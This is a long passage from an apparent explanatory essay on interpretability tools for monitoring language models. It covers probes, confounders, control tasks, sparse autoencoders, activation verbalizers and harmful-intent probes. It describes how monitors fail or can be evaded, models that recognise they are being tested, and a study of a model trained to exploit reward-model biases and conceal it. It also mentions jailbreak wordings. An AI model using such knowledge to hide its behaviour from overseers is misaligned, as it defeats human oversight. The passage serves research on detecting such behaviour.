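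Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from confounders. The comparison alone doesn't quite establish that, because a second probe trained on the ordinary probe's false positives will partly copy it, including anything it got right. An image of a cow in a field, for example, shows four legs and a hide as well as grass, so the second probe could learn features of the animal as well as the background. But the 74% does show that a probe trained without any examples of its concept can come close to ordinary accuracy.

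Their other tests suggest that the ordinary probes detected a mixture of the object and its usual surroundings. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones, average accuracy fell from 83% to 55%. Part of this drop could be due to the odd look of the edited images, although probes trained to match the object's outline fell only from 63% to 59%. Synthetic images made to activate the car probe showed roads and vegetation, and the building probe often relied on the upper corners of a picture, where sky might appear. But the dog probe had evidently found something related to dogs, because pushing activations along its direction raised the network's predictions for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for most unrelated categories.

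The same geometry applies to language models, since 100 examples are also far fewer than 4,096 dimensions. The company could also use the same procedure, running its deception probe on answers known to be honest, training a second probe on the false alarms, and seeing how much of the accuracy remained. The percentages would not transfer, because they reflect how closely objects go with their surroundings in one collection of photographs and how unpenalized probes behave with 100 training images. Engineers also can't cut deception out of a text and paste it onto another background, as they can with a horse in a photograph. They have to rewrite the text to vary its topic, format or tone, and a rewrite may change more than they intended.

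### Control tasks with random labels

The oldest standard check tests whether a probe's accuracy comes from what the probe itself has learned rather than from the model's representations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from the language model ELMo. For comparison, they created a control task by randomly giving each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, so "dog" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn this task only by memorizing which tag goes with which word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

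A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe's accuracy on the real task was therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo, even though it was nearly identical to the linear probe's.

A confounder can give a probe high selectivity, which Barez and colleagues take to indicate that the model encodes the target property. Random labels break the activations' link to anger as well as their link to the refund rule. The company's probe would therefore score 95% on the real labels and about 50% on random ones, a selectivity of 45 points, without detecting the rule at all.

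A small gap between a probe's scores on the real task and a control task can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.5% on a control task with random part-of-speech labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task, although other tests had suggested that this method was the least likely to learn the task by itself. The paper suggests that a model's activations may already encode the information needed for the control task. In this case, that information is which word is present.

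Engineers can test whether a probe relies only on a suspected confounder by randomizing the labels in a way that preserves their relationship to that confounder. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control on probes that predict whether inserting an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat it by an average of 0.28 AUROC on one model and 0.26 on another, so they detected something besides position.

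The company could run a similar test, but only if its engineers already suspected anger. They would shuffle the labels among the angry customers and, separately, among the calm ones. Anger would still predict the shuffled labels 95% of the time, so the control probe would match the real one. Selectivity would be zero, and the engineers would know that they had found nothing beyond anger.

Difference-of-means probes need a different control because they are not fitted to the labels used to score them. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined such probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Noël kept the published method but chose at random which prompt in each contrasting pair to label as the test prompt, which makes the resulting direction meaningless. The published studies had reported the best layer's distance from an AUROC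 of 0.5, and picking the best of many layers raises the score of any direction. Across eight combinations of model and prompt format, the meaningless directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores.

### Classifiers that see only the text

Another check is to train a simple classifier on the words of each example, without access to the model. Noël did this for 400 prompts commonly used to score evaluation-awareness probes. Counts of 725 words separated test prompts from ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.993. Shuffled labels gave 0.515, and prompt length alone gave 0.595. The test prompts were multiple-choice questions, so "choice" and "choices" were among the most useful words for identifying them, while "write" and "message" indicated ordinary requests. Word counts separated a standard set of harmful and harmless requests equally well, and baselines that count short word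 sequences are an important comparison for harm probes in general.

A high text-only score means the engineers can't tell from the dataset whether their probe tracks the concept or its wording. Noël points out that the comparison between the two methods is also unfair, because the word classifier learns from the scoring labels and the difference-of-means probe does not. A low score is only mildly reassuring, because word counts may miss a customer's sarcastic anger that the model registers clearly, in which case anger could still be the confounder.

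### Hard negatives and reversed test sets

Hard negatives are examples that lack the concept but have the properties that usually go with it. For the company, these would be angry customers who were promised refunds the rule allowed. Together with calm customers who were promised refunds it forbade, they would break the link between anger and the label. If half the customers with each label were angry, the probe's accuracy would fall to 50%, which would reveal the failure.

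Abdelwahab and colleagues took sentences from old books as templates and had a language model write two versions of each, one with the concept and one without. In a pair for ambition, the speaker in one version aims "to reach a million followers this year", while the speaker in the other only needs the followers to see something. The two versions have the same structure and much the same vocabulary. This removes differences of topic and form, but the model that wrote the pairs could have introduced regularities of its own.

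A probe's false alarms are another good source of hard negatives, since they show what else it responds to. Engineers who use a difference-of-means probe need to add many of them. As Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues explain, when a confounder appears in 99 of 100 positive examples, the one exception barely moves the average. They also warn that a variation loses its value as a test once engineers have trained on it, so engineers should keep some kinds of hard negative for testing only.

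A reversed test set goes further by making the confounder point to the wrong answer. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests of similar length. Devbunova then used another model to rewrite user requests in benchmark format, and added opening lines from a dialogue dataset to represent tests in a conversational style. The table shows the share of each group that the probe classified as tests, first after training on the original two groups and then after training on all four.

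| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0% | 100% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Ordinary user requests | 0% | 0% |

An error rate of 94.5% is more informative than one of 50%, which a probe might have simply because the text is unfamiliar. A probe that is wrong almost every time must be relying on something that the test set has reversed. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone without the benchmark format had almost no effect, so the format caused the errors.

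The successful retraining is harder to interpret. Devbunova trained and tested the second probe on prompts from the same four collections, so it could have learned to recognize those collections. Some of the first probe's apparent errors may also not have been errors. The model may classify a user's request as a test when it is rewritten as a multiple-choice question, and the probe could be following that classification. A reversed test set can show that a probe follows a given confounder, but a probe that passes may be following a different one. Researchers have built similar test sets for truth and lying.

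An easier check is to vary the wording of the training prompts. Noël built directions for evaluation awareness from 36 pairs of framings around identical task text. Two directions from the same framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different framings averaged only 0.37. Depending on the framing, larger models appeared more or less aware of tests, with correlations between model size and score ranging from −0.99 to 0.94. If the company's deception probe changed this much when the engineers reworded their instructions, its direction would depend heavily on their wording.

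### Intervening on the probe's direction

If deleting a probe's direction leaves performance unchanged, the result is inconclusive because a second copy of the information may remain. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, showed that a drop in performance is inconclusive for the same reason. Suppose h = (y, y) and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), and a newly fitted probe can still read y. If the model relied on the first copy, its performance collapses even though y is still there.

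In small models trained on formal tasks such as tracking nested brackets, Jiang deleted one direction and then fitted a new probe. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. Jiang then deleted one direction after another until no linear probe could beat chance, and compared the damage with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their original accuracy, while deleting random directions reduced it by less than 3%. Some of the same representations had seemed irrelevant when Jiang deleted only one direction.

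More thorough deletion doesn't solve the problem of confounders. Kumar and colleagues showed that if a probe relies on a confounder, deleting the probe's directions also damages the confounder. The model's performance may then drop because it relied on the confounder. This criticism applies to both amnesic probing and Jiang's version of it.

When an intervention along a probe's direction has no effect, the cause may be the method used to fit the probe. A good direction for reading a concept can be a poor one for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains why with a standard linear classifier, whose direction is Σ⁻¹Δμ. Δμ is the difference between the class averages, and Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot within each class. This weighting makes the classifier more accurate but turns the probe away from the direction in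 which the class averages differ.

Spare dimensions make this worse. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analysed probes that predict a number by regression. If we describe the activations by directions that vary independently of each other, the probe gives each one the weight

w = cov / (var + λ/n)

where cov is the direction's covariance with the target, var is its variance, n is the number of examples and λ is the penalty on large weights. Take 8,000 examples and a target with variance 1. A direction that the model uses might have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, so without a penalty its weight is 0.5. An irrelevant direction with a variance of only 0.0001 will typically have a covariance of about 0.00011 by chance, which gives it a weight of 1.1. With λ/n set to 0.1, the weights become 0.45 and 0.001.

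Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with probes for people's birth years. They replaced one person's value along the probe's direction with another's and checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to match. The unpenalized probe read birth years most accurately on its training examples, but swapping values along its direction did no better than leaving the model alone. Swapping along a suitably penalized probe's direction roughly halved the error in the predicted decade, nearly matching a direction optimized for that purpose. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gain from confining probes to directions with a large effect on later computation. This substantially improved steering and mostly preserved detection.

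A successful intervention doesn't show which concept the direction represents. Mueller and colleagues found that steering a single sparse autoencoder feature often changed several unrelated properties of the output, even when the feature appeared to track only one. The company's model probably writes differently to angry customers, so deleting the anger direction would change its replies. The engineers could conclude from this that the model uses a concept of forbidden refunds, when they would only have shown that it uses anger.

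### When a correlate is enough

One could argue that a probe doesn't need to track its concept as long as it raises the alarm at the right times. Sharkey and colleagues give an example in which a correlate is useful. Features that recognize deception may be hard to distinguish from mechanisms that cause it, but a method that flags both can still help catch the mechanisms. This argument is strong when the probe is used as a first filter, followed by a more careful review.

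The reply holds if the correlate keeps accompanying the concept wherever the monitor runs, including in the rare cases the company most wants to catch. This is more likely when the correlate helps produce the behaviour than when it comes from how the examples were collected. The reply also requires that nobody has both the means and a reason to break the link. Customers who discover that politeness gets them forbidden refunds will stop sounding angry. Further training of the model could also weaken the link unintentionally.

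The company would also have to notice when customer anger no longer reliably accompanied forbidden promises, and overall accuracy is a poor guide to that. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 promises are forbidden, and that customers are angry in 95% of the forbidden cases and 5% of the permitted ones. A probe that detects anger catches 950 forbidden promises, raises 4,950 false alarms and is 95% accurate. If customers become more polite and are angry in only 10% of the forbidden cases, the probe catches 100. Its accuracy falls only to 94.2%, because nearly all promises are permitted and it classifies those as well as before.

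Reviewing the alerts would not reveal the 900 missed cases either. The engineers would need to check a large random sample of the promises that the probe had not flagged, because fewer than 1% of those would be forbidden. For refunds, they could compare each promise with the order record. Deception leaves no comparable record, so they would find it much harder to tell whether the correlate still worked.

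## Discovering what a model represents without naming it first

Several of the checks on the company's refund probe worked only if the engineers already suspected customer anger. Bottom-up discovery doesn't require a prior suspicion because it finds patterns first and names them afterwards. If the model represents anger, this method has a good chance of finding it even if nobody thought to look.

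### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild its own input from an intermediate description. In a sparse autoencoder, the description is a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The reasoning is that the whole internet covers an enormous number of concepts but any one sentence involves only a few. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a common design. With x for the activation, it works as follows:

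1. The encoder computes a score for every feature in the dictionary, W(x − b) + c, where W is a table of learned weights and b and c are learned constants. The dictionary usually has many more features than x has numbers.
2. A sparsity rule sets most of the scores to zero. The TopK rule keeps only the K largest, and any negative scores among those also become zero. The remaining list is z.
3. The decoder gives each feature a direction, multiplies it by the feature's score, and adds up the results (plus another constant) to get x̂, an approximation of x.
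4. Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to make the squared error ‖x̂ − x‖² as small as possible.

An older design has no TopK rule and instead adds a penalty on the total size of the scores, called an L1 penalty:

loss = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the scores, ignoring signs, and a larger λ pushes more of them to zero.

For example, an activation might be x = (3.2, 3.9), and a dictionary might have three features that respond to anger, to refunds, and to angry demands for refunds, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder uses the same directions and all constants are zero, the scores are 3.2, 3.9 and 0.6 × 3.2 + 0.8 × 3.9 = 5.04. With K = 1, only the largest score, 5.04, is kept. The decoder returns 5.04 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (3.02, 4.03), which is close to x but not equal to it.

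The L1 loss can compare this description with one that uses the other two features. With λ = 0.1, the results are:

| Description of x | z | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger plus refunds | (3.2, 3.9, 0) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| An angry demand for a refund | (0, 0, 5.04) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The single feature has the lower loss even though it reproduces the activation less accurately. With λ = 0.01, the two separate features would have the lower loss, at 0.07 compared with 0.10 for the single feature. Whether angry refund demands count as one concept or two therefore depends partly on a setting the engineers choose. *Methodological disaster zone* rightly calls each decoder direction a candidate feature.

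### Naming the features

Training produces directions and scores but no names, and a dictionary has too many features for people to name by hand, so engineers usually have a language model name them. They show it texts on which a feature scores high and texts on which it scores low, and ask what the high-scoring texts have in common. To check the proposed name, they have a model mark which texts in another sample fit it, then measure how well those marks agree with the feature's scores. Researchers have used this method on speeches in the US Congress to name features such as "Postal Service or postal reform" and "a person named Katie or Kathryn".

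Naming the features reintroduces human concepts. The naming model uses existing words, so a feature with an unfamiliar boundary tends to get the name of the closest human concept. Suppose the company's model has a feature for harmful requests in a menacing tone. Its highest-scoring texts are all harmful and its lowest-scoring texts are recipes and travel plans, so the name "harmful requests" correctly separates the two groups. The name will also pass the check unless the further sample includes polite harmful requests. The engineers then have the same mismatch they might have had with a probe, but they did not choose the label and may be slower to doubt it.

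A sensible name for a feature doesn't prove that the model learned the concept. Dictionaries trained on networks with random weights can also yield features that seem interpretable, because some of the text's structure passes through even an untrained network. Engineers can check for this by running the same procedure on an untrained copy of the model and comparing the results.

### Known and unknown concepts

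By 2025, sparse autoencoders had a mixed record. In two large comparisons, classifiers built on their features failed to beat simpler methods at detecting a given concept, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give the technique lower priority. Peng and colleagues argue that these results apply only when a researcher can name the concept in advance, as in "does this text mention dogs?" Many good methods already exist for that task. The features are computed from the model's activations and can't contain more information than the activations do, so a classifier that reads the features starts at a disadvantage. Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are more useful when the researcher doesn't yet know which concept to look for.

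The main example is a method for generating hypotheses from labelled text, which Movva and colleagues published in 2025. One dataset paired news headlines with a measure of the engagement each received. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on embeddings, which are vectors that summarize whole texts, and selected the features that best predicted engagement. A language model then named those features, and each name became a hypothesis of the form "headlines that contain this receive more engagement". The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model directly, using topic models or counting short word sequences, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Selecting directly from the embeddings, without a sparse autoencoder, also gave worse results.

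The company could apply this method to its 1,000 refund promises. Anger matches the "forbidden" label in 95% of them, so a feature for customer anger should appear near the top of the list and alert the engineers to the confounder before anyone trains a probe. The engineers would have to confirm each candidate on fresh data because some features will pass a significance test by luck. If a dictionary has 65,536 features and each has a one in a thousand chance of this, about 65 irrelevant features will pass.

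An imperfect feature can also still be useful because of that confirmation step. Once the engineers have thought of anger, they can mark angry customers in the transcripts and stop using the feature. Peng and colleagues point out that this step can reveal a feature's errors, whereas errors in a detector directly cause wrong answers.

In this argument, a concept is "unknown" if the researcher doesn't know that it answers the question, even if people are familiar with the concept itself. For example, someone can know what surprise is without knowing that it attracts readers. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the method can find concepts that people lack, like the one behind AlphaGo's move 37. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge the view that the most important problems involve known concepts. That view is somewhat persuasive for monitoring, where the company already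 knows that it wants to catch deception.

### Activation verbalizers

A sparse autoencoder can describe an activation only as a combination of entries in its dictionary. An activation verbalizer writes a description in ordinary language instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a version developed at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. It keeps the basic plan of an autoencoder but replaces the list of scores with a piece of text:

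1. The verbalizer is a copy of the model under study. It receives a fixed prompt asking for a description of a vector, with the activation inserted in place of one of the prompt's tokens.
2. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens, usually in several short paragraphs.
3. A second copy of the model, called the reconstructor and cut off at the layer the activation came from, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation.
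4. The closer the result is to the original, the larger the verbalizer's reward. Reinforcement learning makes well-rewarded descriptions more likely, while the reconstructor learns from its errors in the ordinary way.

Copies of the model produce nonsense at first, because they have never received a middle-layer activation as an input token. The researchers therefore first train the copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which is asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. After this warm-up, the reconstructions explain about 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations, and further training raises this to between 60% and 80%.

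The reward depends only on reconstruction, so the descriptions could in principle become a private code between the two networks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

The descriptions often contained false claims, including invented details, and further training did not make these claims rarer. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could check claims about the text, but they had no comparable way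 to check claims about what the model believes or intends, which matter most to an overseer.

Interventions provide some indirect support. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The description of its activation at the end of that line suggested the model was already preparing to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers then changed the description's references to a rabbit into references to a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings, although the intervention succeeded only about half the time.

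A verbalizer may also infer things the activation does not contain. It is a capable language model, so a signal for a refund complaint might lead it to add that the customer is angry, because such customers often are. A linear probe is much less able to do this. But a verbalizer may be able to read information that isn't stored along a line, which both linear probes and sparse autoencoders can miss.

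The compute a verbalizer needs limits where the company could use it. Describing every token of a 500-token answer at a single layer would take up to 250,000 generated tokens. Anthropic has used verbalizers to study selected transcripts before releasing models, including to look for signs that a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so.

### An audit for a hidden objective

Discovery methods are hard to evaluate because researchers seldom know what a model represents. Marks and colleagues addressed this in 2025 by training a model with a hidden objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained in the same way.

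The model first trained on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases shared by reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Some biases were harmless, such as higher scores for recipes containing chocolate, while others were dangerous, such as lower scores for advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Noticing one of the resulting behaviors, such as adding chocolate to recipes, was not enough for an auditor to succeed. The auditor had to find their common cause, which was that the model had learned about the biases and was exploiting them.

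The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the model and, depending on the version of the experiment, also use a verbalizer, use a sparse autoencoder or search the training data. Agents with a verbalizer could find the common cause without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found a description of the model's activations that referred to "known reward model biases".

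The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. It had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on data without them. A sparse autoencoder may therefore lack the concept an auditor needs if that concept is rare in its training data.

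The verbalizer wasn't trained on the invented documents either, but it began as a copy of the model that had been. An auditor of a real model could also start from a copy of that model. However, verbalizers didn't significantly increase the number of individual habits the agents found. They also gave no benefit when agents could search just the early training data, where a simple query found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Results also depended on the choice of layer. A verbalizer trained at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not reward models, while one trained just before the midpoint mentioned the habits' cause and sometimes named the Oxford study.

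### What a dictionary can leave out

A dictionary feature that seems to represent a concept can stay inactive on some examples of it. Suppose that the first number in an activation signals harm in general and the second signals fraud, so most harmful requests produce (1, 0) and fraudulent ones produce (1, 1). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) needs both features to reproduce (1, 1), with a total score of 2. If the second direction is instead (0.71, 0.71), that feature alone can reproduce (1, 1) with a score of 1.41, leaving the general harm feature inactive. Both dictionaries are equally accurate, but the sparsity penalty favours the second because its total score is lower.

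In that dictionary, the "harm" feature is zero for every fraudulent request because the fraud feature activates instead. This is feature absorption, which Barez and colleagues list among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, along with duplicated features and "dead" ones. An engineer who looked at the harm feature's highest-scoring texts would see many harmful requests and no sign that fraud was missing. An alarm on that feature would miss fraud, even though the model represents fraud as harmful.

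Two dictionary training runs that differ only in their random starting values can also produce different features, and a broad feature in a small dictionary often splits into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. The engineers' list of concepts can therefore depend on chance and on the dictionary size they chose, which makes it hard to call the list the model's own.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer a more hopeful explanation, that small dictionaries differ from large ones because the small ones are incomplete. They assume that each representation is a sum of a few features from one large underlying set, and prove that, under certain conditions, larger dictionaries recover more of that set, starting with the most common features. Their intuition is that someone who always saw a tree beside a sidewalk might invent one word for the pair, but would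 need separate words once either appeared alone.

Tests of the idea used dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had matches in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for a standard method that doesn't require sparsity. Some broad features that had split at intermediate sizes returned in the largest dictionaries. These results are good evidence that the features aren't arbitrary, although the tests used embeddings from models built to produce them, not the internal activations of a chatbot.

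The theory is less encouraging about rare concepts. If dictionaries recover common features first, deception in customer service may be among the last to appear. Its absence would barely change reconstruction error, the usual measure of quality, which is the share of variation in activations that a dictionary fails to capture. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is deceptive and that a deception signal accounts for 1% of the variation in those answers' activations. Leaving it out would increase the unexplained share of all variation by about one part in a million. Reconstruction error also can't be used to tell which concepts are missing or how much they matter.

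### Whether individual neurons are cleaner units

Researchers turned to dictionaries because a model's individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Each layer contains thousands of neurons. For every token, each neuron computes a number, multiplies a fixed direction by it, and adds the result to the activation. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

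In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata found that the cat and car neuron was responding to a V shape common to both. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main function when their positive and negative values are counted separately. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Some neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things developed from one idea. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how strong a neuron's response must be to count, and on what counts as one thing.

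Several teams have provided more systematic evidence. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neurons would respond to a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which is much easier to rule out than text about a closely related concept. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. Earlier in the year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had reported that a model's computation can be described about as sparsely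 with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features.

According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of leading models' internal workings. The later experiments partly answer Potts but not Hilton. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models, again allowing a 2.9% increase in error. The share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family, but the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold, leaving more to interpret.

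If neurons are good units, engineers can avoid some of the problems of dictionaries, because a model's neurons don't vary with the training run of a separate tool and leave no reconstruction error. The naming problem remains. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has one clear function, but an engineer who had seen it active only in texts about hacking might easily mistake it for a sign of cybercrime. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a concept such as deception may not correspond to a single neuron, even if each neuron has a clear function.

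### From a catalogue to an alarm

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team has shifted its priorities towards work that could help with safety within 18 months, including detecting misaligned behaviour that models don't put into words. Even a complete catalogue of a model's features would not be enough to detect such behaviour, because someone must also decide which features matter and how strongly they must activate to trigger an alarm.

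Suppose the company's engineers pick out 200 features with worrying names and flag any answer in which at least one of them is active. If each is active in just 0.1% of harmless answers, independently of the others, they will flag about 18% of harmless answers. To flag only 1%, they would need each feature to be active in only about one harmless answer in 20,000. They can't tell from a feature's name whether it is that rare, because a feature called "deceiving someone" may respond just as strongly when a customer asks for help with a detective story.

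Experiments with neurons suggest that the choice of units does not remove this problem. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons as detectors without training them on labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. To measure how often such a detector misses deception, the engineers need labelled examples, so they still have to define deception and find genuine cases of it.

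## Harmful intent: probes and discovered features compared

Harmful requests are much easier to collect and label than genuine cases of deception, so researchers have used them to compare trained probes with features from sparse autoencoders. The task is to tell from a model's activations whether a user is asking for help with something harmful. In 2025, two teams reached seemingly opposite conclusions about how well probes do this. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that a linear probe separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, even on new kinds of prompts. Wang, Wei and colleagues, in *False Sense of Security*, found that similar probes could miss every harmful prompt in a new collection.

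### DeepMind's test with new jailbreaks

The DeepMind team chose this task partly because they thought sparse autoencoders might have an advantage. An ordinary probe is dense, meaning it gives a weight to every number in the activation, so it can pick up many faint correlations in its training data. A sparse probe uses only a few features from a dictionary. The team expected this restriction to help on an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, which uses data of a kind absent from the training set.

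They trained on harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection for testing whether models refuse, and harmless instructions from a collection called Alpaca. In an early version only Alpaca contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting them. The team removed this and other differences in format, then made the task harder in two ways:

- They added jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The training set used four, including a role-play set in a coming-of-age show and a string of characters from an automated search. The OOD set used two others.
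- They kept the text of a prompt but turned it into an innocuous task. In training, the user asked the model to count the words in the text, or to ignore it as one item in a numbered list. In the OOD set, the user asked for the text in capitals or for synonyms of its key words.

The labels followed the user's intent, so a jailbroken request still counted as harmful even if the model complied. The OOD set also drew on new sources, including AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, and prompts that look toxic but are not. The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set had 1,014 and the OOD set had 3,850.

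A dense probe at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution (OOD) set. The best single sparse autoencoder features couldn't fit even the training set. Sparse probes with about 20 features fitted it and did nearly as well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the OOD set. Smith and colleagues had predicted the reverse. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

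They also trained probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions, x̂, instead of the original activations, x. For any set of weights w,

w·x̂ = w·x − w·(x − x̂)

so even a small reconstruction error can matter if much of it lies along the direction a probe needs. On familiar kinds of prompt, probes on the reconstructions lost only about 0.002 of AUROC. On the OOD set they lost 0.048, or 0.039 after the extra training on chat data. The reconstructions therefore preserved nearly everything needed to recognise familiar prompts but lost some of what carried over to new ones.

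Smith and colleagues give two main explanations for why the sparse probes did worse than the dense probe. The model may have no basic concept of harmful intent, in which case the dense probe succeeds by blending many concepts and a sparse probe has too few to work with. Alternatively, the model may represent harmful intent simply, but the autoencoder learned the relevant concepts badly or missed them. The team suspects that both contribute. A probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse, even though it can draw on the whole dictionary, which suggests that the autoencoder was at least partly responsible.

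There is also some evidence that models break harm into parts. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched two smaller models for features that affect refusal, using requests from seven categories of harm. Seven features in one model and ten in the other appeared in every category, and these were closely tied to refusal itself. Other features were specific to particular kinds of harm, and suppressing them cut the activity of the refusal features by about half, compared with 5% and 19% for random features. These results resemble what we would expect from a model with separate features for violence and fraud. However, the search covered only features aligned with refusal, and a dictionary can split a general concept into several features even when the model treats it as one.

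### Failures on new collections

Wang and colleagues trained probes on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. In the main out-of-distribution experiment, they combined Alpaca with one of two harmful collections, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, using at most 500 prompts from each. They fitted a support vector machine, a type of classifier, to the last layer's activations at the last token. Accuracy on new prompts from the same collections was above 98% in every case. Accuracy on other collections was very different, as these four examples show.

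| Model | Harmful training prompts | Same collections | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 79.2% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |

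Each figure is the share of prompts classified correctly. The last row has the best results on HarmBench and AdvBench of the 14 combinations of model and training set, and even there the probe missed most of the harmful prompts.

Three further experiments examined what the probes had learned. First, Wang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on counts of words and short word sequences, with no access to the models. These were usually more than 95% accurate on new prompts from the same collections. As in Noël's comparison, the probes could have succeeded using wording alone, but this doesn't show that they did.

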